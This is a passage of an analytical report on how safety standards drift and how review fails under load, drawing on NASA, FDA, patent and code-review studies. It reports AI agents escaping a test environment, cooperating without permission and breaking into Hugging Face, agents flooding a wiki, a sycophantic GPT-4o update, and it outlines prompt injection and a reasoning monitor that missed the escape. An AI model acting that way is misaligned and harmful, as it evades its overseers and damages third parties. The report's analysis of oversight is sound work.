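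The pressure comes from competition among a few laboratories and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think this pressure has already reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a release have to make the case for delay. Vaughan documented that reversal at NASA from testimony and records of the night before the launch. Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on general writing about AI races, which makes the reversal plausible but does not show that it happened in any particular release decision.

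False confidence from past success is easier to recognize. When a company releases a model that passed its safety tests and no catastrophe follows, people take this as a sign that both the model and the tests were good, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. But the next model is more capable, so its predecessor's record is even weaker evidence of its safety than the first 24 shuttle flights were of the safety of a launch in freezing weather.

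Structural secrecy can arise because safety teams, product teams and executives work separately and have different incentives. The main evidence is that several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly that the companies put products ahead of safety. Their testimony deserves weight because few outsiders can observe these decisions. However, satisfied employees rarely resign in public, so the complaints cannot show how common the problem is.

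Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI developers write, carry out and enforce most of the safety policies meant to restrain them. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. The comparison is informative but inexact, because the regulator had decades of authority to lose, while oversight of AI is only beginning. Weak oversight is dangerous even if it was never stronger, but weakness alone is not evidence of drift.

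Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof," since resignations and rewritten safety policies could also come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about this type of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough. They have no direct evidence of the process inside a laboratory. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment shows that containment failed, but not how people had come to accept the risk.

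### A test to separate learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or its standards are drifting. If it is learning, changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety and refine or strengthen the thresholds at which it takes precautions. If its standards are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and entrench clauses that let the company adjust to what its rivals do. Outsiders can check much of this because developers publish successive versions of their policies.

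This test is better than collecting worrying anecdotes because its results could contradict the theory. But the timing part will be hard to carry out in an industry that moves so fast. Suppose a company has loosened its policy five times, and on 40% of all days some competitor has released an important model in the previous two weeks. By chance alone, we would expect two of the five changes to follow a release. Four would look damning, but the probability of four or more by chance is about 9%. Evidence from a single company will therefore probably be weak, and the researchers would need to define an "important" release before they looked at the dates.

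A competitor's new model is also information about safety. It may show that a dangerous ability is easier to build than people thought, or that a precaution works well enough to copy, so a policy change that follows it could reflect both learning and competition. The direction of the change doesn't show why the company made it either, since a company might drop a test because it was expensive or because research had shown it to be useless. The company's stated reasons would help if somebody checked whether the research existed before the change.

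### Trust in AI agents

Organizations that adopt AI can drift into unsafe practice without any contact with an AI laboratory. Security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to them in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger focuses mostly on agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code. Language models do not reliably follow instructions, and an attacker can mislead an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A careful organization would treat an agent's output as untrusted and have a person approve anything important.

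Usually, however, the agent does what it should. According to Rehberger, companies then relax and sometimes drop human approval altogether, because "it worked last time." They confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Willison (2025) quotes this passage in a post of the same title. Willison had worried for some time that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

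The shuttle calculation looks more favorable for an AI agent, because an agent builds up a record much faster. If an AI assistant has handled 3,000 emails without an incident, the failure rate is probably below 0.1% per email. But a company whose staff receive 50,000 emails a day could then still expect up to 50 incidents a day. The record also consists of ordinary emails, so the statistical bound does not apply to the case that matters most, an email written to deceive the assistant.

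Rehberger's argument is an expert's warning and includes no figures on how many companies have dropped human approval or what happened when they did. Some of them may be right to drop it, because if an agent becomes more reliable, checking every action wastes attention that reviewers could spend on harder cases. Whether relaxing the checks is sensible or a sign of drift depends on the evidence that the agent can be trusted. A company gets some of that evidence if it attacks its own agent every month and the attacks stop working. If it relaxes its checks only because it hasn't heard of an attack, all it knows is that it hasn't noticed a failure so far.

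Frequent updates make this worse. As with the hospital's X-ray model, each new version starts without a track record, but people keep trusting the agent out of habit. Rapid change could therefore contribute to normalization even if it tires no one.

### Deviance without a standard

A serious objection to Vaughan's theory is that deviance may be visible only in hindsight. The shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, and NASA accepted most of them without disaster. Investigators who know which part failed can always trace a series of decisions to tolerate it, which will look like a gradual decline in standards. Vaughan herself says that the erosion and the foam did not signal danger at the time in the way they seemed to afterwards. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she said that behavior outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders.

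The objection only partly succeeds for Challenger. NASA had labeled the O-rings as critical before the disaster, and its own documents recorded the waivers, so anyone who had compared the original standard with current practice in 1985 could have seen the gap. The Challenger commission also found that neither NASA nor Thiokol understood why the erosion was happening. Whether people understand a problem's cause is a better criterion than the outcome. Relaxing a standard is reasonable when they have learned something about the cause, but it is drift when they have learned only that the last flight returned safely.

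An investigator can also control for hindsight by asking whether other people were doing the same thing. Patient Safety Solutions recommends asking this after medical errors, because hospitals often blame the person who had the accident and overlook colleagues with the same habit. If most of a ward skips a check, skipping it had already become normal practice before the accident revealed it.

The objection is stronger for AI, where there is often no original standard to compare with. Nobody has established how much testing a new model needs or how closely a person should supervise an agent. Barkett and colleagues point out that a practice that would count as deviant in a mature industry can become the standard. An industry without standards may be more dangerous, but its critics cannot claim that it has drifted, because there is no earlier standard to measure drift against. The theory can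 be properly tested only where a company has written down its own rules, or where a hospital or bank already had rules for the work before AI arrived.

The fourth claim, that safety cuts become the standard when they have no bad consequences, probably describes something that can happen. Two well-documented cases occurred at NASA, and experiments show why people take more risks after a lucky escape. But the claim is unproven as a general rule, because NASA did stop to fix problems it recognized as clear threats, and research from other industries consists mostly of cases chosen because a standard had slipped.

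Normalization of deviance also happens among rested people, so it gives little support to the worry about change fatigue, but exhaustion could still start it. A worn-out reviewer could skip a check for a month, and if nothing went wrong, the team might keep skipping it after everyone had recovered, in which case rest alone would not restore the check.

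## Review under load: does checking get worse as output grows?

Reviewers can skip checks because they have too many changes to read, even when they aren't worn out. Suppose a team can review 100 software changes a week, and that arrivals and review times vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of changes the team can review in a week (here 100) and λ is the number that arrive.

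| Changes arriving per week | Average time in review |
|---|---|
| 80 | A quarter of a working day |
| 90 | Half a day |
| 95 | One day |
| 99 | Five days |
| 120 | Grows without limit |

At 95 changes a week, reviewers do about 19% more work than at 80, but authors wait four times as long. Complaints about slow review will therefore start while the team can still keep up with the work.

If 120 changes arrive each week and the team can review 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week and after ten weeks amounts to two weeks' work. If the team can't add reviewers or turn changes away, it has to let some through unread or spend less time on each. To keep up only by working faster, it would have to cut the time per review by a sixth, which leaves no slack for a bad week. To get the wait back down to one day, it would need capacity for 125 changes a week, which means cutting the time per review by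 a fifth.

This model leaves out fatigue. It also can't show whether shorter reviews are worse, since a team may have been spending time on trivia. Drug regulators and patent examiners have worked under time pressure for decades, and researchers have studied how it affected their decisions.

### Drug approvals near a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration in return for a promise of faster decisions. By 2008 the target was to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The rate of market withdrawals and "black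 box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, was 14% for these drugs and 3% for the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter conceded in July that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records also had gaps. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

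The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three, and the new ratio rests on few drugs, about 13 of 88 (15%) against about 11 of 226 (5%). By a rough calculation, the difference would no longer be statistically significant if four of those 13 drugs had been wrongly counted. That margin is thin, given that each side in the dispute accused the other of missing warnings.

Drugs with worrying trial results also probably take longer to assess, so they are approved closer to the deadline, and they would have had problems later even after a leisurely review. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the earlier work to a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and still found a link between approval near the deadline and later problems. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happens at the end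 of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks. But *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) reran the analysis with cleaned data and additional control variables, and found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was in effect defending itself, though that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong. The deadline studies alone don't settle the question.

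Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying deadlines not set by law. In their data from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64% of approvals in December, compared with the 8.3% expected from an even spread. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia, so the pattern seems to follow the reviewers' calendar rather than anything about the drugs. Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing."

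Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease that year. The excess was larger in years when December was busier. A nine-percentage-point rise in December's share of the year's approvals was associated with about 10% more reports per December drug in the United States. This is close to a direct test of load, and the result is what the queue model would suggest if hurried reviews are worse.

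Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a lax month, so neither factor seems to explain the result. However, the American estimate is only borderline significant with the full set of controls, and doctors and patients report adverse effects unevenly. A drug can also collect more reports because more people take it, though controlling for US sales did not remove the result.

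From these figures, Cohen and colleagues estimated the number of extra deaths a year. They multiplied about 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 reports for a typical drug and then by 20%, which gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports are deaths, so this comes to 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions took the figure as high as 9,000. They treated each drug as the cause of the deaths reported under its name, so the estimate is better as an indication of scale than as a count. They also left out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried December might do some good overall.

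### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The patent evidence is stronger because the time each examiner gets changes by rule. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application, and every promotion to a higher pay grade cuts those hours by 10% to 15%. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and corresponding with the applicant's lawyer.

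Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, tracked individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't receive better inventions. Some promotions raise pay without cutting review time, and examiners reach the same grade after different numbers of years. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of less time from the effects of experience and status.

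As patent examiners got less time per application, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because examiners have to piece together several earlier documents. Time per application fell by about half between the lowest and highest examiner grades compared, and the grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who won an American patent from a more hurried examiner were less likely to win one for the same invention in Europe or Japan, where examiners apply similar rules with more resources per application.

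The law presumes a patent application valid unless the examiner can show otherwise, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. Under the opposite presumption, hurried examiners might have erred the other way and rejected good inventions. Many safety reviews also default to approval. A programmer can approve a colleague's work with one click, but has to find and explain a fault to stop it. The people who wanted to postpone Challenger's launch faced a similar burden.

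Frakes and Wasserman did not measure tiredness, and their result doesn't depend on it. A senior examiner with half the hours per application works as many hours a week as before. One junior examiner, interviewed for a 2010 report on the office's time allocations, described "essentially fighting for my life," so some examiners were clearly under strain. But the hours per application changed on a schedule unrelated to how examiners felt.

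### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software teams now have a version of the patent office's problem in which the amount of work to review has multiplied. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 28 months of internal records from a mid-sized business software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. No employee of the company took part in the analysis.

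The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. AI-authored pull requests went from almost none to about 90% of the total.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
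| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while silent approvals, in which the reviewer clicks "approve" and writes nothing, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and they handled the extra work with silent approvals, which require the least. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the reading load per reviewer more than doubled.

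After the target was set, AI-authored pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others submitted by the same person in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. He et al. interpret the delay as the bottleneck expected when code is written faster but people review it no faster. Review coverage fell for AI-authored and other pull requests at the same time, which looks more like a backlog than misplaced trust in AI.

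One company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and enthusiastic management is a poor sample, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports something similar in public code. It covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter studied. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

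The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80% for those without detectable AI use. It was typically about eight points lower for those with it, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines, however, fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without detectable AI use and to 36% for those with it. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments while the code grew by 183%, the rate would have fallen to 1/2.83, or about 35%. The drop is therefore roughly what fixed attention would produce, if the median contributor is a fair guide to the whole. Another possible explanation is that AI-written code contains more routine lines that deserve no comment.

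Among accounts that submit at least 300 pull requests a quarter, mostly with automated tools, the share of pull requests that had a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30% in mid-2026. Some of that fall comes from a change in which projects were active, because the rate among projects active throughout was about 40%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for fairly popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 61% got no review, and most of the rest were reviewed only by another AI. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

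The 61% mostly reflects projects where little gets reviewed, whoever wrote the code. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones got no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, a difference too small to matter. But human reviewers did different work on the two kinds. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written code. A reviewer who directs an agent may be checking its work closely or just passing the problem back, and a count of comments doesn't show which.

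### Do more faults get through?

Less reading matters for safety only if it lets faults through. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found no sign that it did. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the third of pull requests that no person read had contained many serious faults, some should have shown up within months.

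The measures are crude, though. A reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. The company's records did not include security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The researchers claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch, in which case the move to automation was a reasonable trade.

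Older research gives some reason for concern. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release. That study examined code written by people, who at least understood what they had written.

Surveys across many companies look worse than the single case. DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software professionals each year about how fast they deliver software and how stable it is, meaning roughly how rarely a release breaks something or needs unplanned repair. In 2024, about three-quarters of respondents used AI and thought it made them more productive, yet AI use went with lower throughput and lower stability, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out. By 2025 the sign on throughput had flipped. Teams that used more AI delivered more, but "often at the cost of stability," wrote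 Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, in a review of the year's findings. (Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, describes AI as an amplifier of what an organization already does.)

Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to invent a problem with them. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability linked to AI adoption to a rise in the number of changes, which exposes downstream weaknesses in teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback. That would fit the lack of instability at He and colleagues' company, if its tests were good. Harvey told TechTarget that the effect on stability was no surprise, as people are still adapting to the technology. But DORA's evidence comes from one-time surveys, in which teams that were already shipping unstable software under pressure may also have been the most eager to adopt AI.

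Vendors report much larger effects. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 441% rise in median review time among 22,000 developers, up from 91% in the company's 2025 data. The 20% estimate from He and colleagues is a different measurement, comparing AI-authored pull requests with others after adjusting for author, month and size. The independent figure is still the safer guide, because Faros sells dashboards for spotting review bottlenecks and benefits when those bottlenecks look large.

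### Safety documents that nobody signed

Organizations outside the software industry also have AI drafts to check, including safety procedures. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, an American supplier of workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing and similar jobs. Of the 399 who could see how their workplace produced safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). Only 49% said that anyone independently reviewed the drafts before use.

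Responses to TRADESAFE's question about independent review varied widely by role. Among company leaders, 74% said it took place, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals, who are the most likely to do the reviewing. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) presents the last figure as the 77% of safety professionals who do not report independent review, though some of them may not know whether it happens. A sample of this size must also include few safety professionals, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap between leaders and safety staff, and leaders who believe review is already happening have no reason to hire more reviewers.

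Thirty-six percent of the workers had seen an AI-written safety document with an outdated rule, a vague instruction or a missing step, and 20% had seen a bad outcome that they linked to such an error, most often a near miss. TRADESAFE did not report how often workers see the same faults in documents written by people, and many of those are also out of date. The company also benefits commercially from worry about safety.

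In an experiment within the survey, respondents read about a serious injury caused by a faulty procedure. TRADESAFE randomly varied whether the procedure was written by a human, drafted by an AI and checked by somebody, or drafted by an AI and not checked. The share who blamed the company's leaders or its safety department was 56% for the unreviewed AI draft, 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. A review thus protects managers from some blame even when it fails to catch the fault. That gives them a reason to want a signature on every document, but not necessarily to give the person signing enough time to read it.

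### Hurried, overruled and bypassed checks at AI developers

AI developers check whole models as well as code. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days, rather than the months it once allowed, to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. For a later model, o3, some testers got less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release models ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

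Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can run thousands of known checks overnight, and a long testing period that people mostly spend waiting is no safer than a short one. But skilled people took two months to find one problem in GPT-4, and presumably nobody had thought to automate a test for it. The report doesn't suggest that the testers were tired. It relied on unnamed sources and described how much time the testers had, not what they missed, so it is good evidence of production pressure but weak evidence that checking got worse.

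The next failure happened the same month. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. By the company's account, its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is called. OpenAI released the update because of the good results and later called that the wrong decision. More reviewers or a week off would not have helped. The testers' opinion needed enough weight to stop a release, and so did the Thiokol engineers' opinion in 1986.

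In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the instructions that govern Grok's replies, circumventing the company's review process. It promised controls to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. A review process that one employee can bypass is weak at any workload, and the remedy is a technical control that blocks unreviewed changes.

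According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. These statements show where some insiders think the work is heading, but neither company publishes figures on how much code its staff still read. The open-source numbers are the nearest substitute, though they may be a poor one, since a laboratory can insist on rules that volunteers would ignore.

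### Tired reviewers or too few?

The third of the five claims is that exhausted staff cut safety work. Most of the evidence on review points to a shortage of time instead, and both problems show up the same way, as missed faults.

A manager can't tell from a team's overall miss rate whether its reviewers are tired or have too much to read. For example, two teams might each miss 30% of the faults their manager plants in the code. Reviewers on the first team spend half an hour on each change, and find 85% of the faults in the morning but 55% in the afternoon. They are probably tired, and would benefit from shorter review sessions and more sleep. Reviewers on the second team find 70% all day, but spend only ten minutes on each change. They have too much to read, so rest might not help.

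None of the studies above included that comparison. The patent examiners come closest to the second team, since the office cut their time per application whether or not they were rested. The company with the doubling target is also much like the second team, because its reviewers wrote about as many careful reviews as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny. Its developers may also have worked longer hours. They were active about one more day a month, and work outside office hours rose from 7% to 11% of activity. These increases are small, and some of the rise may be an artifact, since every extra pull request leaves a timestamp. The drug regulators in December could have been tired, hurried or both.

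Fatigue surely adds to the problem. In the BCG survey, workers who oversee a lot of AI output reported more mental fatigue, and a reviewer who has already approved 30 changes that day probably reads the 31st less well. Overload can also cause fatigue, in which case both raise the fault rate. But current evidence suggests that a company that measured only how its reviewers feel could miss most of the problem.

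Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to find a fault, however much time they have. Bodkin and colleagues point to randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were not much faster on average, and they understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If future reviewers learn to program this way, rest and a lighter queue will not fully make up for the missing knowledge.

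Reviewers can also become less careful as the work grows familiar. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act, which may mean that most requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), John Allspaw, an engineer who advises companies on software incidents, describes a similar decline, in which staff edit AI-drafted messages to customers more and more lightly after a run without trouble. He makes clear that his scenarios are invented. They are useful mainly for their ending, in which people who never saw the workload conclude that the developer should have caught the fault in review.

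That conclusion leads to the wrong remedy, such as a reminder to be careful or another signature from the same busy person. Carpenter and his 2008 coauthors thought the FDA should rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines," according to Psychiatric Times. That makes sense for overloaded reviewers even if the paper's estimate of the harm was too high. But to restore the early-2025 load, the company with the doubling target would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had by April 2026, and more to handle longer pull requests. Those reviewers would have to come from the same experienced engineers whose output the company was trying to double.

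## Incident reporting and speaking up

Some faults get past even a careful reviewer, and an organization can learn from them only if somebody reports them. The claim that exhausted staff cut safety work also applies to reporting, but it is hard to test there because the obvious measure, the number of reports, can rise as safety improves and fall as it worsens.

### Why a count of reports misleads

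Suppose one hospital ward has 60 incidents in a year and reports 50 of them, while another has 100 and reports 5. A manager who sees only the reports would think the first ward ten times as dangerous, even though it had 40% fewer incidents and its staff reported a much larger share of them. If the manager then sends inspectors to the first ward, its nurses will probably learn to report less.

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report, and both can change at once. A ward with 50 incidents a month that reports 80% of them files 40 reports. If exhaustion among its nurses raises incidents to 80 and cuts the share reported to 50%, the ward still files 40. People who worry about change fatigue have this decline in mind, but a manager watching only the count would see no change.

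A second, independent count helps estimate how many errors go unreported. Suppose nurses report 30 medication errors in a month, and a pharmacist who has not seen the reports checks the charts and finds 20 errors, 12 of which the nurses had also reported. The nurses therefore reported about 60% of the errors (12 ÷ 20), and the true total is around 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, from the share of marked animals they catch a second time. The method works only if the two searches are independent. Obvious errors tend to turn up in both, which makes reporting look more complete than it is.

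In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) describes a study of medication errors that she took part in at two teaching hospitals. She expected better-led nursing units to make fewer errors. Nurses in eight units answered a questionnaire about their manager and team, while medical researchers looked for errors in patients' charts and asked staff about them. Detected error rates differed roughly tenfold between units, and the units that rated their leadership more highly had higher rates.

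Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were simply more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates or questionnaire results then visited the units, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how open they seemed. The ranking closely matched the detected error rates. Edmondson later became known for her work on psychological safety, a shared belief that people can raise problems or admit errors without being punished.

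Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. The better-led units might really have made more errors, for instance because they treated sicker patients. The assistant's ranking makes Edmondson's explanation more likely, but it is evidence about leadership and openness. She did not measure change or fatigue.

### Silence among tired nurses

The nearest thing to a test of how change fatigue relates to speaking up is the second survey by Xiangwen You and colleagues in Ningxia. They gave 1,067 nurses at five hospitals the change fatigue scale and a 20-statement questionnaire on silence, defined as deliberately keeping work concerns and suggestions to oneself. Silence scores averaged about 50 on a scale from 20 to 100.

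Fatigue and silence had a correlation of 0.44, so each statistically accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other. A nurse whose fatigue is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 8.5 points above average on silence (0.44 × 19.37), which is equivalent to answering one step higher on eight or nine of the 20 statements.

The link was strongest for resigned silence (a correlation of 0.43). One statement in the questionnaire is that people in low positions will not have their suggestions taken seriously. The link was weakest (0.33) for silence meant to protect colleagues or the harmony of the ward, although nurses reported that kind most. This pattern fits the passive acceptance that Cao et al. regard as part of change fatigue. You et al. also describe a common belief among nurses that people who speak up get more work, which gives tired nurses more reason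 than most to stay silent.

The survey did not count incident reports, however, and a nurse who keeps quiet about a clumsy new rota may still report a wrong dose. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If nobody in a hospital objects, managers get no signal to slow down, so silence could lead to more changes and then to fatigue. Nurses volunteered through the messaging app WeChat, which the researchers warn may have attracted the most tired and silent ones and inflated the correlation. They also think respect for hierarchy makes Chinese nurses more likely to stay silent, so the result may not apply to, say, an American software company.

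The survey also adds less to the Ningxia team's larger survey than it seems to, because both ran in the same region in the spring of 2025 and some nurses may have answered both.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

AI developers have published little about how warnings are passed on within their organizations. The fullest record is of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

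| Date in 2026 | Who knew what, and what they did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Testing continued. |
| June 27 | After an automatic alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it was not required. |
| July 5 | After an outage and a second alert, security staff found a break-in on an internal system and began repairs. The leaders handling the incident did not see the significance of the agents' messages. |
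| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A third alert led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement the next day. |

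The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI was asking about the attack without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. The alert that exposed them came six days after the worst of the attack was over and about eight weeks after someone at OpenAI first noticed the behavior.

OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it responded to the early signs and passed them on. Its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved the monitoring with knowledge of what had gone wrong.

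### Fatigue, poor information flow or normalization?

Poor information flow fits this record best. One team had seen the messages in late May, and on-call staff had traced them by June 27. Yet eight days later, the people leading the response did not know that this channel between the agents existed or why it mattered. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

OpenAI's own technical report supports this, explaining that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that recognizing it can require several kinds of specialist. A security engineer who finds and closes a hole has done the job, but someone who studies how models go wrong might also have asked why the agents were cooperating. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve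 restarting it, so the old rules presumably left some of this unclear.

Normalization of deviance partly fits what happened. Staff noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, and each time testing continued or resumed. The July 5 response also looks a little like NASA's habit of repairing a joint and flying again. But people can't come to accept a problem they don't know about, and the leaders did not know about the messages. The only clear act of acceptance on record is the advice of June 27. A series of similar alerts that staff accepted with less and less discussion would be much stronger evidence, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes one.

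OpenAI published nothing that would confirm or rule out fatigue. Neither account gives the hours on-call staff had worked, the number of alerts they had handled that week, or how often their tools and teams had changed. All three alerts fell on a weekend, and July 5 was the day after Independence Day. This is only a guess from the dates, but fewer people may have been at work, and Monday's staff may have received a thin summary of what Saturday's staff had found.

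Rapid change may have mattered in another way. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company's misalignment incidents were caused by insufficient security controls and by models improving faster than the company expected. If on-call staff judged the June alert by what earlier models could do, their expectations were out of date, even if they were well rested. This is closer to the claim about absorptive capacity than to the claims about exhaustion.

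Hindsight makes the June 27 advice look worse than it may have been. The evaluation was a test of hacking ability, so suspicious activity was to be expected. Suppose on-call staff see 300 such alerts a year and one of them is serious. Advice to continue would be right 299 times, but it could still be bad advice if a missed incident does much more harm than an unnecessary pause. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a serious incident is above 1 in 1,000, and in this example it is 1 in 300.

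For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In effect, staff must show that it is safe to continue, as NASA's engineers once had to show that it was safe to launch.

### Nineteen disclosures

The Hugging Face disclosure did not cover everything OpenAI knew. On September 4, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

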